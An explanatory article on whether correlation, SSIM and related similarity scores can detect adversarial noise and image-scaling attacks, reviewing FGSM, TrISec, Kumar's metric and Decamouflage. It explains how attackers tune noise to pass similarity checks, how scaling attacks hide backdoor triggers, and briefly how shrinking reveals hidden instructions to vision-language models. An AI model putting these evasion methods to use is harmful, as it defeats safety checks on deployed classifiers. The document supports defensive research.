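# Correlation and structural similarity as detectors of adversarial perturbations in images

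## Adversarial noise, correlation and structural similarity explained

An adversarial perturbation, or adversarial noise, is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. The altered image, called an adversarial example, usually looks the same as the original to a person, but a classifier that recognised the original as a stop sign may label the altered version a speed limit sign. One proposed defence compares the suspect image with a reference image and raises an alarm when the two are less similar than they should be. Two common measures of similarity are the correlation coefficient, which comes from general statistics, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from the study of image quality.

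NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes adversarial examples under evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the input image, not the training data or the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs.

### How an attacker makes the noise

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to search for the smallest change that moves an image to a label of the attacker's choosing while keeping every pixel within its legal range. These changes made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale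 from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels out of 255.

In a test on small pictures of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial noise about sixteen times weaker left none. So the damage comes mostly from the pattern of the noise rather than its strength.

L-BFGS is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shortcut, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one calculation per image. It starts from the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for each pixel the direction and speed at which the loss changes when that pixel gets brighter. The attacker then throws the speeds away and keeps only the signs: +1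 where brightening the pixel raises the loss, −1 where darkening it does. The last step is to multiply this pattern of plus and minus ones by a small number ε and add it to the image:

x' = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Here x is the original image and x' is the adversarial example. The attacker clips pixel values to the range 0 to 255. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label, the loss measures the distance from that label, and the attacker subtracts the pattern instead of adding it.

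In FGSM, ε is a global scaling factor, a single number that multiplies every pixel's change. The term follows *TrISec* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018), a paper about attacks on traffic-sign recognition, which describes earlier attacks as relying on "only a single scaling factor". An attacker who wants fainter noise can reduce ε until the attack is about to fail. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that this search follows one fixed direction, and fainter noise may work in another.

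Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that such tiny changes matter because they add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. The change per value stays at ε however large the image is, but the change in the sum grows with the number of values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A stronger network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can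 still read the digits after a change this large because the originals are practically black and white. A much smaller ε is enough for ordinary photographs. The paper's best-known example changes the label of a photograph with an ε that corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not optimal. Its successors take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and cut off any change beyond ε. In these attacks ε is only a ceiling, and the size of the change can vary from pixel to pixel. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, call this ceiling the perturbation budget. In practice the attacks use most of it. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, examined 1,000 adversarial examples from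 AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks, and found that about 70% of the pixel changes were exactly plus or minus ε. Budgets are small today. *VoteAlign* (2026), a study of detectors, allows its attacks 3 grey levels out of 255.

### Four ways to compare two images

Let x now stand for the pixel values of the reference image and y for those of the suspect image. The simplest comparison is the mean squared error (MSE). It takes the difference at each pixel, squares it, and averages over all N pixels:

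MSE = Σ (x − y)² / N

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, and turned round so that higher means more alike:

PSNR = 10 · log10(255² / MSE)

FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, except for pixels that hit the ends of the range and the few with a gradient of zero. The MSE is therefore about ε² for any image, so the MSE and PSNR can be calculated from ε without measuring them. If ε is 3 grey levels, the MSE is about 9 and the PSNR is about 38.6 dB. Random noise of plus or minus 3 at every pixel would give the same two values.

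The correlation coefficient, r, is Pearson's measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation. Write μx and μy for the average pixel values, σx and σy for the standard deviations (how widely the pixels spread around the average), and σxy for the covariance, which is large when the two images are bright in the same places and dark in the same places. Then

r = σxy / (σx · σy)

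The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1. If the suspect image is a copy of the reference with the brightness or contrast turned up, r is exactly 1 as long as no pixel values are clipped at the minimum or maximum. A photographic negative of the reference gives −1.

Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik, Hamid Sheikh and Eero Simoncelli designed SSIM to predict how good a picture looks to a person, not to detect attacks. *Image Quality Assessment* (2004), which introduced SSIM, proposes uses such as monitoring video quality on a network or tuning a compression program, and tests the index against human ratings of 344 compressed images. Wang and his colleagues objected that MSE ignores what kind of error a picture has. They damaged one photograph of a boat in several ways, each time with an MSE of 210. The version with all pixels shifted in brightness looked nearly perfect and had an SSIM of 0.990.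 The blurred version scored 0.705 and the heavily compressed one 0.695, and both looked plainly worse.

SSIM gets there by comparing small patches of the two images on brightness, contrast and structure separately, and multiplying the three results:

brightness = (2·μx·μy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)

contrast = (2·σx·σy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)

structure = (σxy + C3) / (σx·σy + C3)

The brightness term is 1 when the two patches have the same average, and falls as the averages move apart. It responds to relative change, so a shift of two grey levels from mid-grey leaves it at 0.9999, while the same shift from pure black lowers it to 0.62. The contrast term compares the spread of the pixel values in the same way. The structure term is nearly the correlation coefficient between the two patches, and would equal it exactly if C3 were zero, as *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical study of the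 index, notes.

C1, C2 and C3 are small constants that keep the fractions stable when a patch is very dark or very flat, since otherwise the formula would divide by something close to zero. The usual choice is C1 = (0.01 · 255)² = 6.50 and C2 = (0.03 · 255)² = 58.52 for 8-bit images, with C3 at half of C2. That last choice lets the contrast and structure terms merge, and the whole index becomes

SSIM = (2·μx·μy + C1) · (2·σxy + C2) / ((μx² + μy² + C1) · (σx² + σy² + C2))

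This formula scores one patch. The SSIM of a whole image is the average of the scores from a window that slides across it pixel by pixel. The original version uses an 11 by 11 pixel window and gives more weight to the pixels near its centre. The score is 1 only for identical images. It can drop below zero, but rarely does with ordinary damage.

Software packages compute SSIM differently. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared a dozen implementations and found that they used different window shapes and treated borders differently, and that some shrank the image first. A detection threshold tuned with one package may therefore be wrong for another. Many users also convert both images to grey before computing SSIM, so a colour change that leaves the grey values the same does not affect the score.

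All four measures are calculated from the same few statistics. The MSE is σx² + σy² − 2·σxy + (μx − μy)², and SSIM uses all of these statistics too. But the formulas divide by different things, which can make their results very different. Wang and colleagues added random noise to a picture, then searched for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM at the same MSE. The noisy picture had an SSIM of 0.302, while the highest they found was 0.934 and the lowest was −0.541.

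### One window by hand

A window of four pixels is enough to illustrate the formulas. Let the reference pixels be (100, 104, 96, 100), a nearly flat patch of mid-grey, and let the noise be (4, −4, −4, 4), which FGSM with ε = 4 could produce. The suspect pixels are then (104, 100, 92, 104).

Both patches average 100, so the brightness term is 1. The reference pixels differ from their average by 0, 4, −4 and 0, which gives a variance of (0 + 16 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 8. The suspect pixels differ from theirs by 4, 0, −8 and 4, for a variance of (16 + 0 + 64 + 16) / 4 = 24. The covariance multiplies the differences pair by pixel pair: (0 + 0 + 32 + 0) / 4 = 8. From these,

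r = 8 / √(8 · 24) = 0.577

SSIM = (2 · 8 + 58.52) / (8 + 24 + 58.52) = 74.52 / 90.52 = 0.823

The same noise on the same pixels has lowered the correlation most of the way to 0.5, but SSIM is still fairly high because of C2. This constant is added to both the numerator and the denominator, and in a patch this flat it is larger than all the patch's own statistics combined, so it pulls the ratio towards 1. Without C2, SSIM would be 16 / 32 = 0.5, lower than the correlation.

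Changing the global scaling factor while keeping the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) gives the following.

| ε (grey levels) | MSE | PSNR (dB) | Correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.1 | 0.943 | 0.987 |
| 2 | 4 | 42.1 | 0.816 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 16 | 36.1 | 0.577 | 0.823 |
| 8 | 64 | 30.1 | 0.333 | 0.538 |

These numbers depend heavily on how flat the patch is. Suppose the reference had ten times the contrast, with pixels (100, 140, 60, 100), and the noise were again (4, −4, −4, 4). The MSE is still 16, but the correlation and SSIM are now both 0.990. The noise is small relative to the variation in this patch, and C2 is too small to affect SSIM noticeably.

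For the same reason, the correlation for a whole photograph should be much higher than 0.577. Pixels across a full image may easily have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels. If the noise is unrelated to the picture, ε = 4 then gives a correlation of 50 / √(50² + 4²) ≈ 0.997. SSIM is computed window by window and averaged, so sky or a blank wall can lower it even when the rest of the picture is busy. A correlation computed once over the whole image does not measure regions separately, and a detector that uses it has to rely on differences in the third decimal place.

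### From a score to a detector

To detect attacks with a similarity score, a defender needs a reference image and a threshold, and treats any suspect image that scores below the threshold as an attack. Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli used the undamaged original as the reference, but a defender rarely has it in practice.

Defenders usually set the threshold using harmless images alone, because they don't know in advance what the attacks will look like. They score a large set of harmless images against their references and choose a threshold that a small share of them, say 2%, falls below. This share is the false positive rate, the proportion of harmless images that the detector flags. It stays at 2% only as long as later harmless images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the same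 procedure for a detector based on a model's internal activity, but there high scores are suspicious, so the threshold goes near the top of the range.

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. It depends on what counts as an attack. *VoteAlign* counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the noise was added and incorrectly afterwards. This seems the right choice, since there is little reason to detect noise that doesn't fool the classifier. A study that also counts failed attempts may report a quite different rate for the same detector.

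Neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate means much alone, because a detector that flags every image catches every attack. Even a small false positive rate can overwhelm the user with false alarms. If 10 out of 10,000 images are attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate flags 9 attacks and about 200 harmless images, so more than 95% of its alarms are false.

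Many papers summarize a detector's performance in a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless image. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

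AUROC can mislead because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that no one would use. A detector might rate 5% of harmless images, perhaps the grainy ones, as more suspicious than any attack, and rate every attack as more suspicious than the other 95%. Its AUROC would be 0.95, but it would catch no attacks at a false positive rate of 2%. Real detectors can come close to this. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of malicious text prompts, found that on some kinds of attack a detector had a high AUROC but caught few of them at the low false positive rate that a working system needs.

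## The view that similarity checks catch noise scaled by a single factor

*TrISec*, the traffic-sign paper that named the single scaling factor, claims directly that correlation and SSIM can expose adversarial noise. It mainly presents a new attack, and uses the claim about detection to explain why older attacks are not good enough. Khalid and colleagues released the paper in 2018 and presented it in 2019 at a conference on testing and robust system design.

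Khalid and colleagues start from the premise that an attack must both change the model's answer and go unnoticed. FGSM uses the gradient only for the first goal. For the second, the attacker can only lower the single factor that scales the noise. The attack never measures how similar the altered image is to the original, so they expect the image to score poorly on correlation and SSIM. A system that computed those scores could then reject the image even if a person saw nothing wrong with it. They conclude that FGSM and L-BFGS will fail against such a system.

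L-BFGS fits this description less well because it minimises the noise. But it measures the noise much as MSE does, and two images with the same MSE can have different SSIM values.

The same group, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, gave a different account in *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (2018). They describe an attacker who typically first chooses some goals, such as correlation coefficients, then adds random noise and adjusts it until it is faint enough. Attackers who worked this way would already be controlling the correlation. But the formulas for L-BFGS and FGSM in the same overview have no correlation term, so the account in *TrISec* seems more accurate.

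### A traffic-sign reader with several layers of security

Khalid and colleagues imagine a self-driving car with several levels of security. A camera takes a picture, preprocessing cleans it up, and a neural network identifies the road sign. They write that attacks on the training data mostly leave noise that preprocessing can deal with or that engineers notice when they validate the model. An attack on the finished system may have to get past the preprocessing, the correlation and SSIM checks, and possibly a person looking at the picture.

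The group did test one of these layers. In *FAdeML* (2018), Khalid, Hanif and colleagues placed smoothing filters, which replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours, in front of the same kind of network that *TrISec* attacks. They tried L-BFGS, FGSM and BIM (the basic iterative method, which is FGSM in many small steps) on five tasks:

- a stop sign to be read as a 60 km/h limit
- a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h
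- a left turn as a right turn
- a right turn as a left turn
- a no-entry sign as a 60 km/h limit

All the attacks succeeded when the attacker could insert the noise after the filter. When the noisy picture had to pass through the filter, the network again named the signs correctly, but with less confidence. Averaging over more neighbours helped up to a limit of 32. Beyond that, the network's accuracy fell because the filter also removed features of the signs. The group then designed an attack that takes the filter into account and still succeeds.

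*TrISec* follows the same plan with similarity checks in place of filters, but Khalid and colleagues built no detector. They calculated correlation and SSIM for attack images but did not run harmless images through a check, so they measured no false positives and did not show where harmless images would score. Their limits, 0.95 for correlation and 0.99 for SSIM, are targets for the attacker to reach.

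*TrISec* computes both scores by comparing the attacked image with the clean one. The attacker has the clean image because the attack starts from it, but the car may not have it. In the group's overview of security threats, the attacker gets access to the images right after the camera, in which case the later stages receive only the altered version. A similarity check would need a second copy that the attacker could not alter, perhaps one that the camera stores or sends separately. But if the car had a copy it could trust, it could give that copy to the network and ignore the suspect one.

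### Turning the noise down

Khalid and colleagues used a VGGNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmarks, a public collection of sign photographs. The version in the filter experiments has five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and one fully connected layer, which combines those patterns to classify the image.

With unscaled FGSM noise, the attacked image had a correlation of 0.72 with the clean one and an SSIM of 0.29, both far below the limits. The noise was then multiplied by smaller and smaller factors. The attack still worked at 0.01, but at 0.001 the network read the sign correctly.

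In the first pair of scores, the correlation of 0.72 implies noise nearly as strong as the variation in the picture itself, assuming the noise is unrelated to the picture. If the picture's pixels have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the noise has one of about 48, since 50 / √(50² + 48²) ≈ 0.72. The SSIM of 0.29 is also very low compared with other attacks. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has a mean SSIM of 0.85 when the noise limit is 8 grey levels, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32.

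A similarity check would easily catch the unscaled noise, but almost anyone looking at the image would notice it too. An attacker who can reduce the noise will do so, so the check needs to catch the faintest noise that still fools the network. In this experiment, the factor for that noise is between 0.001 and 0.01. The claim that using a single factor makes the attack detectable holds only if the similarity scores are below the limits at that factor, and the text of *TrISec* doesn't give the scores even for 0.01.

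The group's other FGSM demonstration, in the overview, used noise of about this strength. Khalid and colleagues used ε = 0.007 to attack a VGGNet trained on the same signs. They took that value from Goodfellow and colleagues to keep the noise imperceptible. They report no similarity scores for the resulting image either.

### An attack with both scores in its goal

*TrISec* instead makes the two scores, correlation and structural similarity, part of the attack's goal. The attacker needs the trained network but none of its training images, hence "training data-unaware" in the paper's full title. The attack uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to find how to change the picture so that the network's output moves towards the wrong label. It then compares the result with the clean picture. If either score is too low, it shrinks the noise and continues.

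With δ for the noise, CR for the correlation coefficient and SSI for the structural similarity index, the two update rules are

δ ← δ · (1 − CR)

δ ← δ · (1 − SSI)

In the first iteration the correlation was 0.901 and the SSIM was 0.8133, so both missed their limits. The first rule multiplies the noise by 1 − 0.901 = 0.099, which leaves about a tenth of it. The second rule leaves a little under a fifth of the noise when the SSIM is 0.8133. By the end both scores were close to 1, and the network still gave the wrong answer. Khalid and colleagues report that the final images went unnoticed both in "subjective" tests, in which people looked at them, and in "objective" tests, which used the two scores.

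If the noise is unrelated to the picture and no pixels are clipped, a correlation of 0.901 means that the noise is 0.48 times as strong as the variation in the picture. Applying the first rule once cuts this to about 0.048 and raises the correlation to 0.999, well above the limit of 0.95. But noise at a tenth of its former strength may no longer fool the network, so the attack has to modify the noise again.

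The rules remove the most noise when the similarity score is already high, which is the reverse of what one might expect. At a correlation of 0.9, the first rule removes 90% of the noise, but at 0.3, where the image is much more degraded, it removes only 30%. Each rule also multiplies the whole noise pattern by one number, just as a global scaling factor does. If the final images are better than FGSM images with a small ε, the improvement must come from the attack recalculating the pattern between cuts.

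### Why one score was not enough

Khalid and colleagues wanted to use SSIM as well as correlation because one attack image in their own results had passed the correlation limit while its noise was still visible.

If a picture has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, noise of 16 grey levels gives a correlation of 50 / √(50² + 16²) ≈ 0.952, just above the correlation limit. Noise that strong is easy to see on a smooth surface such as the face of a sign. It barely lowers the correlation for the whole image, but it lowers SSIM much more because SSIM is computed over small windows. At the 16-level noise limit in *RAID*, the mean SSIM is 0.63, far below 0.99.

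This suggests that the SSIM limit in *TrISec* is much stricter than the correlation limit. For an ordinary photograph, a perturbed version with an SSIM of at least 0.99 will nearly always have a correlation above 0.95 too. The correlation check would therefore add very little, except by catching colour changes that some versions of SSIM miss.

### A case where the original is available

Some systems do have the clean image. In *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches*, Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin (2026) built a check for face photographs that uses the stored original as the reference. Their attack is a patch, a small altered area pasted onto the face. They made the pattern with FGSM, refined it with a diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise step by step), and blurred it to make it blend in.

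The check compares the suspect photograph with the original in several ways and flags the picture if any one of them gives a positive result. An SSIM score below 0.98 is positive. The system also computes four perceptual hashes, each of which reduces an image to a short string of bits that should change little when the picture changes little. A difference of more than 5 bits in any hash is positive. The system also looks for segments of the image that have changed unusually much. Sayyafzadeh and colleagues tested 500 attacked images. The images' SSIM scores ran from 0.9354 to 0.9579, all below the limit, and the system flagged every one.

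This is good evidence that SSIM can detect an alteration when the defender has the exact original. We can't infer much from it about the scaling factor, because pasting a refined and blurred patch onto a face is a different operation from spreading faint noise over a whole picture. Using the original as the reference also makes the task easier than it would be in a car. An untouched copy of the stored photograph scores exactly 1, so a limit of 0.98 will never flag it. A new photograph of the same person, with the head at a slightly different angle, would probably score far below 0.98 even without an attack. The method suits an investigator checking whether someone has altered a particular file, but not a camera at a border gate, which has no earlier copy of the picture it has just taken.

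### A general metric that needs no original

A few months before *TrISec*, Kumar (2018) proposed a method that doesn't need the original image, in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*. Kumar objected that designers had to recalibrate earlier detectors whenever attackers changed their method, and wanted a single number that would separate clean images from adversarial ones whatever the attack.

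Kumar treats an image as a matrix, a grid of numbers, with a separate block for each colour channel. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called its singular value. In most pictures, a few patterns have large weights and contain nearly everything a person would recognise. For one handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the first five weights were much larger than the rest.

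Adding noise changes all the weights, but a theorem limits how much. No weight can change by more than the largest singular value of the noise itself. For faint noise this is negligible next to the large weights. The small weights may be no bigger than the noise, however, and they can change out of all proportion. The metric therefore leaves out the large weights and adds up the squares of the small ones:

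ρ = s_m² + s_(m+1)² + ... + s_P²

Here s_1 is the largest weight, s_P is the smallest, and m is the position where the small weights begin. Kumar sets m to the first position where the weight is at most 1% of the largest in 95% of the clean training images. He then computes ρ for all of those images and records the 5th and 95th percentiles. The detector treats a new image as clean if its ρ falls between these two values and flags it otherwise.

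Kumar's method thus replaces the reference image with a collection of clean pictures of the same general kind as the ones the detector will see. This requirement is far easier to meet than that of *TrISec*, whose check needs the clean version of the suspect picture. But clean pictures differ a lot among themselves, and the metric flags 10% of them by design. The defender can move the two cut-off points to get fewer false alarms, at the risk of missing attacks.

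Kumar tested the metric on FGSM and two multi-step attacks, with ε from 0.01 to 0.3 and the same cut-offs throughout. On handwritten digits it caught all the adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes, it caught 90% at the two lowest values of ε, but only 78% to 81% at 0.3. The drop is unexpected, because stronger noise should disturb the small weights more and be easier to detect. Kumar attributes the lower scores on CIFAR-10 to the dataset, where others had also found detection harder, but doesn't explain why the scores fall as the noise grows.

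At the other extreme, the metric failed on FGSM images with ε = 0.0001. Kumar expected this because the change in ρ shrinks with the square of ε, so noise a hundred times fainter changes ρ about ten thousand times less. An attacker can therefore also evade the metric by reducing a single factor, provided the image still fools the network. Kumar doesn't report how often images did so at that strength. If his pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a grey level, and saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase the noise.

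## The view that a suspect image can be compared with a processed copy of itself

Kumar's metric uses a collection of clean pictures instead of the original image. A defender can also make a reference from the suspect image itself, for instance by smoothing it, shrinking and enlarging it, or passing it through a neural network that redraws it. The defender then compares this processed copy with the suspect image and flags the image if the two differ too much.

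This comparison works only if the processing changes attacked images much more than harmless ones, which it always changes somewhat. An untouched photograph would score 1 in the face check by Sayyafzadeh and colleagues, but it may score 0.9 or 0.7 against a processed copy of itself, depending on the picture and the processing. The detector will miss an attacked image whose score falls within this ordinary variation.

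### Why shrinking can change a picture

Comparing an image with a processed copy of itself has worked best against image-scaling attacks. In these attacks, an image shows different content after software shrinks it to the model's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels. In an example from *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), a person sees a sheep in the original picture, but the shrunken version that reaches the classifier shows a wolf.

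*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) explains that most shrinking algorithms use only a small fraction of the pixels. The simplest algorithm, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel of the large image for each pixel of the small one. To shrink 800 by 600 pixels to 224 by 224, it reads 50,176 pixels out of 480,000, or about one in ten. An attacker can put the wolf into those pixels and leave the rest of the sheep unchanged. Bilinear and bicubic scaling can also skip many pixels, but they blend several neighbouring pixels into each new one, so the attacker has to change more of them.

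The attacker starts from a source image S and a target image T, and looks for the faintest change Δ that makes S shrink to T:

minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |shrink(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes, and ε is the error the attacker will accept in the small image. The attacker needs to know the shrinking algorithm and the input size, but nothing else about the classifier. The classifier correctly classifies the small image it receives, so even a classifier that resisted all adversarial noise would still label it "wolf".

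Newer systems, such as vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, face the same problem. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) used shrinking to reveal hidden instructions to such a model. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) studies similar attacks.

A defender can prevent image-scaling attacks by using area scaling, which gives every pixel equal weight. Quiring and colleagues still see a need for detection, because a defender who only prevents attacks doesn't know whether anyone is attempting them. Some defenders also want to check a collection of images before they publish it or train on it, and others can't change the software they use.

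### Shrink, enlarge and compare

Decamouflage has two methods that use similarity scores. The first shrinks the suspect image to the model's input size, enlarges it back to its original size, and calculates the MSE or SSIM between the result and the original. A harmless image comes back slightly blurred, but an attack image that looks like a sheep at full size and a wolf when shrunk comes back as a wolf.

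A three-by-three block of pixels shows how this amplifies the hidden change. Suppose all nine pixels had a value of 100, and the attacker lowered the middle one, the only one the shrinking algorithm reads, to 20. The MSE between the original and suspect blocks is 80² / 9 ≈ 711. Shrinking keeps only the 20, and enlarging by simple copying fills the whole block with it. The result differs from the suspect block at the other eight pixels, so the MSE between those two blocks is 8 · 80² / 9 ≈ 5,689. In a flat area like this one, shrinking by a factor of k in each direction and enlarging again multiplies the attacker's MSE by k² − 1.

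The second method applies a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value in a small window. With a 2-by-2-pixel window, the dark pixel in the example would spread to four pixels. Kim and colleagues tried several filters and found that this one brought out the hidden picture best. They again compare the filtered image with the input using MSE or SSIM.

A third method counts bright spots in the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of waves. It does not use a similarity score. The full system runs all three methods and decides by majority vote.

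To set the thresholds, Kim and colleagues made 1,000 attack images from one public photo collection and searched for the values that best separated the attacks from the 1,000 originals. They then tested the detectors on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 originals from a second collection, Caltech 256. The run times are for an ordinary desktop computer.

| Processing | Measure | Threshold | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Harmless images flagged | Time per image |
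|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge | MSE | 1,714.96 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 11 ms |
| Shrink and enlarge | SSIM | 0.61 | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 137 ms |
| Minimum filter | MSE | 5,682.79 | 98.6% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 11 ms |
| Minimum filter | SSIM | 0.38 | 99.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 174 ms |

The 99.0% is probably a misprint. The test had as many attacks as harmless images, so error rates of 0.3% and 0.1% imply an accuracy of 99.8%. SSIM therefore did about as well as MSE after shrinking and enlarging, and slightly better after the minimum filter, but took at least twelve times as long.

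The minimum filter needs looser thresholds than shrinking and enlarging because it damages harmless images more. Harmless images had an average SSIM of 0.74 and an average MSE of 1,952 after the filter, compared with 0.91 and 219 after shrinking and enlarging.

The algorithm printed in *Decamouflage* contains an error. It flags an image when the score is at or above the threshold, whichever measure is used. This is right for MSE, which rises as two images become less alike. But SSIM falls, so the printed rule would flag most harmless images and miss most attacks. Kim and colleagues could not have got their results with this rule, so their own program presumably flags low SSIM scores.

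### Thresholds from harmless images alone

Kim and colleagues then repeated the test with thresholds set from 1,000 harmless images alone, so that 1% of those images were flagged. With copies made by shrinking and enlarging the image, MSE and SSIM each caught every attack and flagged 1.0% of the harmless images, for an accuracy of 99.5%. With copies made by the minimum filter, SSIM missed 0.6% of the attacks and had an accuracy of 99.2%.

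Kim and colleagues also tried thresholds meant to flag 2% and 3% of harmless images. On test images from a different collection, the detectors flagged exactly 2.0% and 3.0%, and the team concludes that a threshold set on one collection works on others. Such an exact match is surprising, though, because two collections of photographs seldom have quite the same mix of smooth and detailed pictures.

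Some of the attacks that Decamouflage missed may have been harmless. Kim and colleagues submitted them to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, and most did not get the label the attacker wanted. The researchers argue that an image that passes Decamouflage will often no longer work as an attack, but they did not design attacks to test this.

### A re-test with more varied pictures

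Quiring and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied collection, and with many shrinking ratios. They made attacks from 1,000 pairs of pictures and kept only images that looked like the source and shrank to the target. This left 585 attack images for each of seven combinations of shrinking algorithm and software library. They added 585 harmless images, used half of the total to set thresholds with a target false positive rate of 1%, and tested the detectors on the other half.

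They added two references of their own. A selective median filter replaces only the pixels that the shrinking algorithm reads, each with the median (the middle value) of its neighbourhood. In the nine-pixel example the median is 100, so the filter restores the original block exactly. A selective random filter copies a randomly chosen neighbour into each of those pixels. Most pixels in a harmless photograph resemble their neighbours, so either filter changes little.

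The table gives results for attacks that replaced the whole picture and attacks that replaced a small area. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. The share of attacks caught can be calculated from the accuracy and the false positive rate.

| Self-made reference | Measure | Accuracy, whole picture | Attacks caught, whole picture | Accuracy, small area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge | SSIM | 76.21% | 54% | 49.51% |
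| Shrink and enlarge | MSE or PSNR | 98.54% | 98% | 49.68% |
| Minimum filter | SSIM | 85.15% | 72% | 49.80% |
| Minimum filter | MSE | 64.65% | 31% | 49.61% |
| Selective median filter | SSIM | 99.80% | 99.7% | 50.15% |
| Selective median filter | PSNR | 94.30% | 90% | 49.78% |
| Selective random filter | SSIM | 98.54% | 98% | 50.02% |
| Selective random filter | PSNR | 81.52% | 64% | 49.68% |

SSIM after shrinking and enlarging, which had seemed nearly perfect in *Decamouflage*, caught only about half of the attacks. Quiring and colleagues don't explain the drop, but blur is a likely cause. The more a picture shrinks, the more fine detail it loses, and SSIM penalises that loss heavily. The blurred boat in the experiment by Wang and colleagues had an SSIM of 0.705 and an MSE of 210. By the thresholds in *Decamouflage*, that picture is fairly close to being flagged on SSIM but far from it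 on MSE. With many shrinking ratios in the test, some harmless pictures would score as low as attacks, and a false positive rate of 1% would then require a very low threshold.

With the selective median filter, SSIM instead does better than PSNR. This filter leaves most of the picture untouched, so a harmless image loses little detail. In an attack image, it removes scattered dots. This strongly affects SSIM in smooth areas but has less effect on PSNR, which averages the error over all pixels. The gap was widest for bicubic scaling, where the filter replaces more pixels. In one library, accuracy with PSNR fell from 98.81% for nearest-neighbour scaling to 87.20% for bicubic, while accuracy with SSIM stayed above 99.6%.

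These results don't show whether SSIM or MSE is generally the better detector. The choice depends on how the processing changes harmless images.

### Attacks on a small area

In the second experiment, shrinking the picture revealed only a small black square in a corner. An attacker can use such a mark as a backdoor trigger. If a model trains on marked pictures that carry a false label, it may learn to give that label whenever the mark appears. Image-scaling attacks hide the mark from a person who checks the full-size training pictures.

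The square covers 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the small image, less than half a percent. Every detector that compared whole pictures performed close to chance, because the average score hardly changed.

To find such marks, Quiring and colleagues shrank the suspect image once directly and once after the median filter, and divided both results into patches. They calculated the PSNR for each pair of patches and subtracted the lowest value from the average, so that one unusually different patch would give a high score. This raised the accuracy to 75.72%. Its accuracy was only 49.95% on attacks that replaced the whole picture, probably because every patch had changed and none stood out. Another version, which uses only the pixels that the shrinking algorithm reads, had an accuracy of 76.38% on small areas and 96.54% on whole pictures.

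### Why MSE and PSNR must detect equally well

Kim and colleagues recommend MSE but advise against PSNR. In their histograms, the PSNR values of attack images and harmless images overlapped heavily. They suggest that PSNR is too sensitive to peak errors.

This can't be right, because PSNR is only the MSE on a reversed logarithmic scale. The "peak" in its name is the highest possible pixel value, a constant 255, not the largest error. Every MSE threshold therefore has an equivalent PSNR threshold that flags exactly the same images, so PSNR must separate any two groups of images that MSE separates. For example, the MSE threshold of 1,714.96 corresponds to 10 · log10(65,025 / 1,714.96) ≈ 15.8 dB. In the re-test, the two measures had identical results.

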